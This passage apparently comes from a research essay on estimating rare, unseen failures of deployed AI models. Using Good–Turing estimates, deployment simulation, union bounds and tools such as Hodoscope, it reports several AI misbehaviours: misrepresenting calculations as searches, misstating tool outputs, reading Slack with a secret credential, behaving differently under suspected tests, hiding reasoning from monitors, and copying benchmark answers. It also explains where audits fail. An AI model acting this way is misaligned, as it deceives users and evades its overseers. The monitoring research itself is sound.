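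The worst case looks much like an AI company's logs. Berend and Kontorovich construct it from one very common type and K − 1 rare types that each have a probability of 1/(n + 1). In the example, the common type would be satisfactory conversations, and 999 failure types would each occur about once in 700,000 conversations. The expected unseen mass would then be almost exactly 5.3 in 10,000, so nobody can lower the limit much without assuming more about the failures.

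The figure of 5.3 in 10,000 is an average over possible samples, so the rate could be higher for a developer with an unlucky sample. *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) proves that the unseen mass exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most e^(−nε²). Setting this probability to 5% gives ε = 0.21% for 700,000 transcripts, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.26%, or 26 in 10,000, most of which is again an allowance for chance. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) derives a bound that also holds with high probability when the number of types is known.

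The weakness of this limit is that it depends on K, the number of types. With 10,000 types instead of 1,000, the limit on the expected unseen mass rises to 53 in 10,000. If the number of types has no maximum, there is no such limit, and Berend and Kontorovich proved that the expected unseen mass can then fall arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful here because the analyst doesn't need to know how many types exist.

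### Program paths as species

Software testers have used the Good–Turing estimate on far larger samples than most AI logs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. He compares this to trapping insects in a rainforest and estimating how many species have been missed. Each input is an individual animal, and its species can be any discrete property of what the program does with it, such as the path (the sequence of instructions the program follows).

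In the main example, Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to display images. A species consisted of a path and a record of whether the program crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 singletons and no crashes. The estimated chance that the next input would belong to a new species was 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were only 95 singletons, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

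Böhme argues that this number also caps the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability. Suppose a detector makes the program crash whenever an input exposes a memory error, and no input has done so yet. If the next input exposes one, it will belong to a new species, even if it follows a familiar path, because no earlier input combined that path with a crash. The chance of a crash therefore can't be greater than the chance of a new species of any kind. Since there have been no crashes, the number of singletons is the same whether or not the definition of a species includes crashes.

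The argument is valid, but the rule of three gives a much tighter limit on the same risk. If 63.6 million independent inputs have produced no crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 3/63,600,000, or about 5 in 100 million. The path-based estimate is about 150 times higher. Böhme mentions an older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an error at 1/(n + 2), and argues that information about species makes the estimate more accurate. But the path-based estimate gives a looser limit on the errors that the detector recognises than counting crashes does whenever there are more than three singletons.

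Singletons are more useful for measuring how much of a program's behaviour the tests have not yet reached. Böhme tested this on six widely used programs, with ten 100-hour runs on each. After 96 hours, the estimated chance of a new path differed between programs by up to four orders of magnitude, but the ten runs on any one program gave estimates within the same order of magnitude. The estimates could still be wrong, because the experiment did not compare them with known true values.

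Böhme checked a related estimate, of the total number of paths, against the number that AFL had found by the end of each run. After one minute, the estimate was about seven times too high for one program and 90% too low for another. It came within 10% in 12 hours for four of the six programs, and in 48 hours for the other two. But the final count was incomplete for at least one program, the XML parser libxml2. AFL had found about 7,700 paths in it after 100 hours, and found about 3,200 more when Böhme let it continue to 800 hours.

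AFL caused some of the early errors because it violates the method's assumption that the probabilities of the types stay fixed during the test. It keeps inputs that have led to new paths and modifies them to make further inputs, which changes those probabilities. Sometimes it finds a "magic number", a code at the start of a file without which the program rejects the input. Many new paths then open up at once, and nobody could have predicted them from the earlier singletons. A chatbot's logs could change in a similar way if users discover a trick and share it.

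Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, answers a more basic objection, which the computer scientist John Rushby raised in 1992. An engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will respond to loads in between, because its behaviour changes smoothly. Software can work on one input and fail on a nearly identical one, so Rushby saw little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones. Böhme replies that the statistics don't assume smooth behaviour. This is correct, because the Good–Turing estimate concerns only how often new behaviour will occur, though a developer may care more about what that behaviour will be. An unseen mass of one in a million is reassuring if the worst unseen failure is a garbled picture, but much less so if it lets attackers take over the computer.

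Böhme also acknowledges that detectors have the same limitation as graders. If an input lets an attacker gain extra privileges and the test setup doesn't check for this, the fuzzer will record the input as a success.

### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply similar ideas to machine learning to ask how often a system will face a situation for which it has too few examples. They divide possible situations into states, choose a minimum number of examples, τ, and define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of states with fewer than τ examples in the data. When τ is 1, this is the unseen mass.

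One of the paper's two main tests used data from wearable sensors, from which software works out what the wearer is doing. The other used records of 275 hospital admissions, with the first four digits of the main diagnosis code as the state. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% in both. The paper takes this agreement as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine-learning systems in use.

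The evidence for this is weak. The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method, but according to its methods section, the results use simple frequencies, with each state's probability equal to its share of the sample. A state that never appears then has a probability of zero, so the unseen mass is always zero. The experiments therefore don't test the Good–Turing estimate. In the hospital data, about 261 of the 275 admissions, or 95%, had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times. This is unsurprising with so few admissions and so many possible diagnoses, and the figure would have been much lower if the researchers had sorted admissions by affected organ. The sensor data also reached 95% only after the researchers had divided tilt and movement into especially fine categories.

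A large blind-spot mass also doesn't mean that a system performs badly. Pal and colleagues point out that a system's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy in well-covered states and in blind ones. A system that handles rare situations as well as common ones loses no accuracy, and a language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before.

### Sorting all behaviour or only failures

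A company could apply the Good–Turing estimate to its AI logs in two ways. It could sort every transcript by what the user wanted and what the model did, as Böhme sorts inputs by path. Or it could first pick out the failures and sort only those.

A program can sort transcripts into types without anyone judging which are harmful. Suppose it divides one million transcripts into 8,000 types, of which 3,000 are singletons, meaning they appear only once. The estimated unseen mass is 0.3%, or 300 in 100,000. This is an upper limit on how often the model will do something unlike anything in the logs, and therefore on how often it will do something both new and harmful. The limit is loose because most new behaviour is harmless. For example, a request for a Latin sonnet about a dishwasher may well create a new type.

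More seriously, the estimate does not bound the rate of failures within the 8,000 types that have already appeared. For example, a program that sorts conversations by subject would have filed GPT-4o's praise for the idea of a soggy cereal cafe under business advice, along with thousands of sensible replies.

Reviewers could deal with this by reading one transcript of each type, or 8,000 transcripts instead of a million. This saving in labour is the strongest reason to sort everything. If reviewers find no harm, and if all transcripts of a type are equally harmless, only the unseen types can be harmful, so the total rate of harm is at most the estimated 300 in 100,000. But the second condition is hard to meet. If 5,000 transcripts belong to a type called "medicine doses" and four of them recommend a lethal amount, a reviewer who reads one at random has a chance of less than one in 1,000 of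 picking a dangerous one.

Sorting only failures gives far lower estimates, such as the 1.2 in 100,000 from 12 singletons. But someone has to recognise the failures first, and the estimate covers only the kinds they would recognise. If nobody had noticed anything odd about GPT-5.4's "calculator hacking", for example, the roughly 246 instances in 700,000 replies would have counted as satisfactory and added nothing to the number of singletons.

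Reviewers also have less need for the estimate once they can recognise every kind of failure, because they can count failures directly. If they find 1,000 failures in a million transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the total failure rate is about 105 in 100,000, including failures of types that have not yet appeared. From the 12 singletons, they can estimate that only about 1.2 of these 105 are likely to be of unseen types. This helps a company judge whether its list of failure types is nearly complete, for example before it builds a separate grader for each one, but is little help in judging how safe the model is.

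### How finely to sort

Even with the same logs, the Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on what the analyst counts as one type. Suppose 600 of one million transcripts contain an invented source. If the analyst treats all inventions as one type, that type is not a singleton and adds nothing to the estimated unseen mass. If the analyst sorts them by the kind of source, such as a book, a court ruling or a patent, perhaps three kinds appear only once, and they add 0.3 in 100,000. If each invented title is its own type and 580 titles appear only once, they add 58 in 100,000.

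The estimate depends on how finely transcripts are divided into types. If all transcripts belong to a single type, the next one must too, so the estimate is zero. If two transcripts belong to the same type only when they match word for word, nearly all of them are singletons, and the estimate is close to 100%. Both estimates are correct, since the next transcript will almost certainly contain a sentence that nobody has written before, but neither helps anyone decide whether to release a model.

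Between these extremes, merging types can only lower the unseen mass or leave it unchanged, because a merged type is unseen only if all its parts are. Splitting types has the opposite effect. Berend and Kontorovich use this in a proof, repeatedly splitting every type into two equally likely halves until the expected unseen mass approaches 100%. Pal and colleagues found that the blind-spot mass also rose as they defined finer states in a public set of sensor data. They sorted 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, divided these into 44 states by the tilt of the sensor, and then divided those into 78 by the intensity of movement.

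Program paths seem to be a natural unit, but even counting them requires choosing which ones to treat as the same. AFL groups together paths that use the same connections between parts of the program a similar number of times, because there would be far too many exact paths. AFL applies this rule identically every time, whereas nobody has an equally precise rule for deciding whether two conversations show the same failure.

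Some methods avoid fixed types by measuring how similar items are. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to items with a distance between them. An analyst chooses a radius and counts the items that have no neighbour within it, and these items take the place of singletons. Many programs can represent a conversation as a point in space, so the method would be easy to apply to logs. But the estimate then depends on the chosen radius and measure of distance.

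A company that chooses the rule after seeing the results can get almost any estimate it likes. It could put all 12 singleton failures into a category called "miscellaneous" and report an unseen mass of zero. Fixing the rule beforehand and reporting the estimate for several levels of detail would be more honest. One reasonable rule is to treat two failures as the same type if a grader written for one would also catch the other. Under this rule, the unseen mass is the rate of failures that the company's graders would miss if it wrote one for every type in the sample.

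### How labelling errors create singletons

The estimate is also sensitive to labelling errors, because ordinary transcripts far outnumber singletons. Suppose a grader wrongly reports a failure in one of every 100,000 satisfactory transcripts, or about 10 in a million. If the grader describes each false alarm differently, they become 10 extra singletons, and the estimate rises from 1.2 to 2.2 in 100,000.

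The effect is much larger when a company sorts all behaviour. If a program labels 99.9% of transcripts correctly, which would be excellent for most other purposes, but gives each of the rest a label that it never uses again, a million transcripts will yield 1,000 false singletons. The estimated unseen mass will then be at least 100 in 100,000, even if every real type has already appeared many times.

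Language models that write their own labels are especially prone to splitting one type of failure into several. A model might label one transcript "invented court case" and another "fabricated legal citation", which turns one doubleton into two singletons. The usual remedy is to give the model a fixed list of labels, including "other" for failures that fit nowhere else. But this can cause the opposite error, because 40 unrelated failures labeled "other" look like one common type and contribute no singletons.

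When only failures are sorted, there are few enough singletons to check by hand. Someone could read all 22 in the example above and discard the 10 false ones. However, this check can only lower the estimate. To find real singletons that the grader filed under a common type or did not report as failures, reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the other transcripts.

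## The view that each unseen type can be capped separately

A developer may worry less about the total rate of unseen failures than about whether any single type is common. A fault that affects one reply in 1,000 needs fixing at once, but a hundred faults that each affect one reply in ten million may do less damage than the model's ordinary mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI have therefore tried to put an upper limit on the rate of each unseen type instead of estimating the total.

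### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The cap comes from Williams and colleagues' study of deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model before its release. The researchers cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, and then graders count the listed ones. After the release, the researchers run the same audit and graders on real conversations with the new model.

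Real conversations supply situations that no test writer would have thought of, and they make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The study argues that simulation "largely decomposes coverage into a sample-size problem" and an auditing problem. A failure can escape because the sample doesn't contain it or because the audit misses it. OpenAI points out that simulating more traffic improves coverage, so coverage depends on computing power rather than on writing new tests. But more computing power mainly helps with the sample size, and an audit that can't recognise a failure in 700,000 replies may not recognise it in seven million.

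### A cap for up to ten unknown types

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, filing them publicly with the planned analysis before looking at the results. The third was that no new type of misalignment occurs in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate. They tested it on the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 12 to March 26, 2026, rather than on simulated ones.

They assumed there were at most ten new types, and that the audit would find every type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They accepted a 5% risk that any type above the threshold would go undetected. By the union bound, they could allow each of the ten types a 0.5% chance of going undetected.

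Suppose a type has a true rate of θ. In N independent replies, its expected number of instances is λ = Nθ. It can escape the audit only if it appears nine times or fewer. For a rare type in a large sample, the probability of this is very close to

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

If λ is 10, this comes to 46%, so a type that should appear ten times on average will often fall short. The probability drops to 7% when λ is 15 and to 0.5% when λ is 20. An expected count of 20 therefore gives the required threshold:

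θ = 20/700,000, or about 2.86 in 100,000

If ten types all had this rate, the chance that at least one appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%. If both assumptions hold and the audit finds no new type, the researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that no unseen type has a rate of 2.86 in 100,000 or more.

A much smaller sample can give almost the same figure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a failure with a rate of about 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. This applies the rule of three to a single type and assumes a grader that needs only one instance. Williams and colleagues needed seven times as many replies because they allowed for ten types and an audit that might need ten instances.

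The calculation treats the replies as independent. If they come in clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, as in Kaur's example, 700,000 replies are equivalent to about 206,000 independent ones, and the threshold rises to 9.7 in 100,000.

### The number of types and the quality of the audit

The cap depends little on the assumed limit of ten unknown failure types. With 1,000 types, each can be allowed only a 0.005% chance of escaping. The required expected count then rises from 20 to about 27.2, which raises the cap by only 36%, to 3.9 in 100,000.

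The threshold grows almost in proportion to the number of instances the audit needs to be sure of finding a type, but only very slowly with the number of types. If the audit needs 100 instances, the expected count has to be about 128, and the threshold rises to 18 in 100,000. If it needs 1,000, the threshold rises to 155 in 100,000.

If an audit doesn't recognise what is wrong with one reply, it will probably pass over other replies of the same type for the same reason, so its misses are rarely independent. If they were independent, and the audit had the same probability of noticing each instance, that probability would need to be only about 26.5% to give a 99.5% chance of noticing at least one instance of a type with an expected count of 20.

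The study assumes perfect recall for types that appear at least ten times, and the cap is sensitive to small departures from this. If the audit had a 1% chance of overlooking such a type, the union bound on the joint risk for ten types would rise from 5% to 15%. With a 10% chance, the bound would be 105%, which guarantees nothing. At that rate, even a single new type could escape with a probability of about 10%.

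Williams and colleagues also assume that the procedure will approve each type as new. After the audit proposes a type, an independent adjudication decides whether it belongs to a category already listed. One such category, "lying about tools", covers misstated tool outputs and invented results. Its rate in GPT-5.4's real use was 206.8 per 100,000 replies, or about 1,450 in the sample. If a new form of deception involving tools appeared 20 times, the adjudication could place it in this category, and the cap would not apply because it would count as part of a known type.

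The limit of ten types also depends on how finely the adjudicators divide failures into types. A broad type that appears 100 times would be easy to find, but if the adjudicators split it into 20 narrow types with five instances each, the audit could miss all of them without violating the assumption about its recall. There would then be more than ten types, so the calculation would not apply.

### What the cap allows

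A rate of 2.86 in 100,000 is low for one user but not for a large service. A service that sends ten million replies a day could have up to about 286 failures of a single unknown type each day and still be within the cap. The cap is the same whether the failure is an odd choice of words or a leaked password.

Ten unknown types could together cause up to 286,000 failures per billion replies. The same assumptions allow a smaller upper bound on the total. If the audit finds every type that appears ten times or more, each type it misses appears at most nine times, and ten such types appear at most 90 times. A count of 90 in 700,000 replies gives a 95% upper bound of about 15.3 in 100,000, or 153,000 failures per billion replies, as long as no reply shows more than one type.

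The number of types affects this total much more than it affects the cap on each type. With 1,000 types, the audit could miss up to 9,000 instances, and the upper bound on their combined rate would be 1.3%, or 13 million failures per billion replies.

Lower caps require much larger samples. Under the same assumptions, a developer would need 200 million replies to rule out types that occur once in ten million replies. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure this rare would probably not appear in a simulation of one million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one instance would be about 10%. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misalignment is likely and then correcting for the bias. This works well for known failures, but for an unknown failure the developer has to guess which conversations are likely to provoke it. For example, oversampling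 arguments about medicine would make it harder to find a failure that occurs only in requests for knitting patterns.

The samples for AI agents are often smaller, since each task can involve hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the new model took on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models. Under the assumptions used for GPT-5.4, a sample of this size would support a cap of 37 in 100,000 tasks for an unknown type. The monitor flagged 34 tasks, or 63 in 100,000, for serious misalignment, such as using a secret credential to read Slack messages without permission. The cap for one unknown type would therefore be more than half the measured rate for all the kinds of serious misalignment that OpenAI tracked.

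By then OpenAI had increased the number of misalignment categories in this monitoring from 6 to 11. The company says it wanted to be more comprehensive, and some of the added categories may have been familiar problems. Still, the list almost doubled, which is a reason to treat a limit of ten unlisted types as an assumption rather than an observation.

### The result for GPT-5.4

The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Under the assumptions in the preregistration, this supports the third hypothesis, that every new type of misalignment had a rate below 2.86 in 100,000 during those two weeks. The hypothesis covers misalignment, such as deceiving users about work the model has done, but not new kinds of disallowed content. It applies only to the traffic the researchers sampled from.

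Williams and colleagues filed their preregistration on March 6, 2026, six days before the measurement window opened. They revised it once, on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic, which changed their forecasts for the 20 known failure types. They kept the same hypotheses, measurement window and statistical tests, and no one on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21. The revision didn't affect the cap on new types, which doesn't use the forecasts.

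The researchers found two errors in the figures for the other hypotheses. They had miscalculated the comparison forecasts, which came from deliberately difficult prompts, and had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. With both errors corrected, the simulation did not forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates better than assuming they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's (p = 0.66). It did forecast them better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers caution against calling this result confirmatory because they found the errors after seeing the outcomes.

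Registering a threshold makes the third hypothesis more useful than a vague statement that nothing new turned up, because other people can check the calculation and dispute its assumptions. It doesn't make those assumptions true, however. The evidence that the audit would have found a new type is much weaker than the evidence that the sample would have contained one.

### Calculator hacking as a test of the audit

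In the study, Williams and colleagues tested their audit on only one new type of failure, calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 did sums in its web browser and presented them as searches. They later ran the audit on a simulated deployment of that model and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before the release. They describe this as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, based on one fairly common behaviour.

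The test was easier than the one the cap requires. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the analysis. It occurred about 246 times in GPT-5.4's real use, where it was already a tracked category. A type right at the threshold would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies. An audit that finds a behaviour as common as calculator hacking may still miss one that is 12 times rarer. Calculator hacking may also have been easier to recognise than other failures, because the logs contain both the browser command and the reply that misrepresents it.

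A limit of ten seems generous given that the study recorded one novel type across its four GPT-5-series releases, but that record includes only the types that someone noticed. If the audit tends to miss a certain kind of failure and nobody else reports it, the record will not include it either.

Calculator hacking also shows why a cap based on simulated replies would be less reliable than one based on real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but Williams and colleagues measured 35.2 in real use, about 21 times more. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a more accurate forecast. At the real rate, 200,000 replies would contain about 70 instances, but a simulation of that size would contain only three or four at the forecast rate, too few for the audit to be sure of finding the behaviour.

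If the simulation underestimated a new type by the same factor, a simulated rate of 2.86 in 100,000 would correspond to a real rate of about 60 in 100,000. This was the largest error for GPT-5.4, so it may overstate the usual error. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that a perfectly faithful environment would have kept all errors within a factor of about 2.5. They have since corrected one suspected cause, a difference in how the simulation sampled replies.

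In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls this forecasting exercise a pilot, warns that the full range of real contexts is hard to reconstruct, and says it used the estimates mainly to check for large increases in bad behaviour.

Simulating an agent's deployment is harder, because the outcome depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools. At first, another model comparing a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. A rate of 50% would mean that the runs were indistinguishable. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. In the later simulation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed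 signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a cap based on those runs will be too low.

Some further evidence suggests that old conversations can provoke new failures. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had newer models write the last reply. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in its real deployment, although the model in the original conversations was years older. This supports the idea that a sample of conversations will contain new failures. But the researchers counted calculator hacking with a grader that already had a description of it, so the experiment leaves open whether an audit would notice new failures without one.

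### Capping every short description at once

The union bound can cover far more than ten or 1,000 types. Suppose there are M possible descriptions of a failure, and each one picks out a definite set of replies. If a type has a rate above r, the chance that it is missing from n independent replies is at most (1 − r)^n, which is less than e^(−rn). The chance that any such type is missing is therefore at most M × e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

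n = (ln M + ln 20)/r

With 95% confidence, a sample of this size contains at least one instance of every type that occurs at a rate above r. The sample size grows with the logarithm of M, so a moderate sample is enough even for a very large number of descriptions.

A computer can store 2^200 different descriptions in 200 bits, or about 1.6 × 10^60, so ln M is about 138.6. Adding ln 20, which is about 3.0, and dividing by 700,000 gives a rate of about 1 in 5,000. A sample of 700,000 replies will very probably contain an instance of every type that has a 200-bit description and occurs more often than that.

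Two hundred bits are enough for 25 characters of plain text, such as "cites made-up court cases". To turn such a phrase into a definite set of replies, a developer needs a fixed grader that always gives the same verdict for the same description and reply. The grader could be, for example, a particular language model with a particular prompt. Most of the 2^200 possible strings are gibberish, but including them does no harm as long as the grader gives some verdict on each.

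The rule of three doesn't apply if an analyst reads the logs first and then writes a description that fits none of them. The bound of 1 in 5,000 still applies, because it holds for all 200-bit descriptions at once, including one the analyst picked after reading everything. The grader must still be fixed in advance, independently of the logs. This bound is looser than the one available to an analyst who writes a description before seeing the logs and then counts zero instances. That analyst can cap the rate at 4.3 in a million, while an analyst who has seen the logs can cap it only at about 202 in a million.

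A developer doesn't even have to set a maximum length. The union bound allows unequal shares of the 5% risk, so the developer can assign a description of L bits a share of 5% × 2^(−L). These shares add up to no more than 5% if every description finishes with an end marker, so that none is the beginning of another. A type with a description of L bits is then very likely to appear in the sample if its rate is above

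(L × ln 2 + ln 20)/n

The bound is weaker for failures that take longer to describe. If the description fills a page of 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, the bound is about 1.6%. The method is therefore most useful for failures that someone could describe in a few words.

The following table compares the effects of the number of types and the number of instances an audit needs. Each entry is the highest rate per 100,000 replies that an unnoticed type could have, given 700,000 replies and 95% confidence. The middle entry in the first column of figures is the threshold from the GPT-5.4 study.

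| Instances the audit needs | 10 types | 1,000 types | 2^200 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 18 | 21 | 53 |

No audit exists that could recognise each of the 2^200 types after ten instances. Such an audit would support a cap of 25 in 100,000, only about nine times the cap for ten types.

### Infinite families of failures

Some families contain infinitely many types of failure, so ln M is infinite and the formula above gives no bound. For example, a developer might count a reply as a failure if it takes longer than x seconds, where x can be any positive number. But any two cut-offs between the same neighbouring response times in a sample give the same set of failures, so the whole family can divide a sample of n replies into failures and non-failures in at most n + 1 ways.

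The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family is in this sense. It is the largest number of items for which the family can pick out every possible subset. The family of cut-offs has a VC dimension of 1. It can pick out or exclude any single reply, but if one reply took three seconds and another took eight, no cut-off can pick out only the faster one. Rules of the form "between x and y seconds" have a VC dimension of 2.

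A sample is called an ε-net for a family of types if it contains an instance of every type in the family whose rate is above ε. David Haussler and Emo Welzl proved in 1987 that a large enough random sample of n replies will probably be an ε-net for any family with a finite VC dimension, even an infinite family. They imagined a second sample of n replies. If a type has a rate above ε but is missing from the real sample, it will probably appear at least εn/2 times in the imaginary one. They then pooled the 2n replies and split them at random into a real half and an imaginary half. If the pool contains at least εn/2 instances of a type, the chance that they all end up in the imaginary half is at most 2^(−εn/2).

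A family of VC dimension d can pick out at most (2en/d)^d different subsets of the pooled replies, where e is about 2.718. Applying the union bound to these subsets instead of to the infinitely many types, and doubling the result to allow for the imaginary sample, puts the chance that some common type is missing at no more than

2 × (2en/d)^d × 2^(−εn/2)

With 700,000 replies and a 5% risk, ε is about 7.8 in 100,000 for d = 1 and 54 in 100,000 for d = 10. If a program represents conversations as points in a 100-dimensional space, the family of classifiers that divide the space with a flat boundary has a VC dimension of 101. The sample will then very probably contain an instance of every failure type that occurs at a rate above about 1 in 230 and that one of these classifiers could separate from other behaviour.

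The developer can leave individual failure types undefined, but has to fix a restricted family that they come from. If any set of replies could count as a failure type, one type would be "every reply that is not in this sample". That type would have no instances in the sample, yet it could include nearly everything the model will ever write. No sample size would help, because the family of all possible sets has an infinite VC dimension.

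### Being in the sample and being noticed

These results guarantee that the sample contains an instance of each common type, but they don't help anyone find it. A type with a short description and a rate of 1 in 5,000 would appear about 140 times in 700,000 replies, but an analyst who doesn't know the description has no way to search for it. A computer that checked a billion descriptions a second would need about 5 × 10^43 years to try all those of 200 bits, and most of the matches would be harmless. Testing so many descriptions would also risk false alarms.

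An audit therefore has to rely on judgement about which replies deserve attention. In a conversation with calculator hacking, the sum may be correct and the user satisfied, so someone who reads only the replies will see nothing wrong, however many they read. They would also have to look at the browser command and find it odd that the model had presented a calculation as a search.

Reading the model's reasoning can make such failures easier to recognise, and the graders for misalignment in the GPT-5.4 study had access to it. This help may not last, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to. If a model hides the evidence, an audit may need 100 instances of a failure instead of ten to find it, or may not find it at all, even though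 the failure appears in the sample just as often.

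## The view that failures must be found before they can be counted

Nobody can read 700,000 replies closely, so an audit needs a way to choose which ones to examine. Some researchers work mainly on this choice. They try to show a person unfamiliar failures quickly, and leave estimating the rate until someone has described the failure and written a rule for it.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, call this unsupervised monitoring. Their tool picks out distinctive actions by AI agents, and a person then decides whether anything is wrong. Because the tool doesn't judge the actions itself, Zhong et al. measure how many actions a reviewer has to read before reaching the first real problem, rather than the tool's recall.

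This approach still needs a rule for what counts as a failure, but researchers write the rule after the search, so a search that finds nothing gives no number.

In Clio, an earlier method from Anthropic (2024), a language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group. Analysts can then browse what people use Claude for without listing topics beforehand. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that come from too few users, which would also hide a failure that only a few people have encountered.

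### Looking for rare behaviour

If a system mostly works, its failures should look different from its ordinary behaviour. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* to find conversations in which users didn't get what they came for. They take unlabelled conversations from one application, add a marker to the end of each, and train a small language model to predict the last reply and the marker. They then show the model a conversation without its marker. If the model predicts the marker, the conversation resembles the finished ones. If it predicts further turns, something was probably left undone, and those turns suggest what it was.

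The method assumes that most of the conversations succeeded. If most of the training conversations contain the same failure, the model will learn to treat it as normal. Soroka and colleagues argue that an analyst would notice frequent failures just by looking. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though some testers felt that something was off. The tests were also fairly easy. The researchers made most of the incomplete conversations by cutting finished ones short at a random turn, and a conversation that stops halfway is easier to spot than one that ends politely with a wrong answer.

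Most rare behaviour is harmless. A user who asks for a lasagne recipe in Esperanto will probably get an unusual but harmless reply. Harmful behaviour can also be common. In one of the three data sets that Zhong and colleagues studied, about one in six of a model's actions was an attempt to look up the answers to its test. A search for unusual actions would have missed these because they were so common.

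Zhong and colleagues also tried a search that spread its choices as widely as possible over different kinds of action, which favours isolated actions. On average, it took 11, 149 and 40 actions to reach the first real problem in the three data sets, compared with 6, 91 and 29 when reading at random.

### Comparing groups of agents

Hodoscope relies on differences between groups, which can be several models on the same tasks or one model on several sets of tasks. A model that developers have trained hard to pass tests may cheat in ways that weaker models don't, and a model may misbehave on one benchmark because only that benchmark has a loophole.

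The tool first splits each agent's record into single actions, such as a command typed into a terminal. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely reason, leaving out the names of files and projects. For example, a command that displays 21 lines of a file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", with the reason "For inspecting surrounding logic". Without the summaries, actions could be grouped by project instead of by purpose.

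An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for similar summaries. Another program reduces these lists to a two-dimensional map on which similar actions lie close together. For each group g, Hodoscope estimates how densely the group's actions fill the map around each point p. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups. If there are K groups, the difference is

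Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [sum of f_h(p) over the other groups h]/(K − 1)

where f_g(p) is the density of group g at that point. Suppose one small area of the map contains 10% of a model's actions, and 2%, 1% and 0% of the actions of three other models. The others average 1%, so the first model is well above them and the area appears red on its map. If all four models had 10% of their actions there, the difference would be zero, however harmful the actions were.

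A reviewer clicks on points in the red areas, reads the original commands and decides whether they are a problem. The tool can also produce a reading list. It scores each action by its distance from the nearest action already on the list, multiplied by a weight based on the density difference, so the list soon covers several kinds of behaviour. Actions outside the red areas have a small weight, so they can still appear.

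Zhong and colleagues write that the density difference serves as a visual guide, "not as a statistical test". The method therefore gives no error rate for a red area, and two groups of runs by the same model on the same tasks would produce some red areas by chance.

They also acknowledge that the tool works less well when a misbehaviour is equally common in every group. If all chatbots flatter their users equally, comparing chatbots won't reveal the flattery. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so 700,000 similar actions would cost about $2,070.

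### Copied answers in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite the code removed from a software library. Its maintainers had left the old versions in the project's history, where an agent could list them with the git log command and copy the missing code.

Zhong and colleagues found this by comparing 15 models. A cluster of history commands stood out on the map for MiniMax-M2.5, and when they opened a few of these actions, they saw the model finding the original code and copying it. They told the maintainers, who removed the history. The five affected models then scored lower:

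| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

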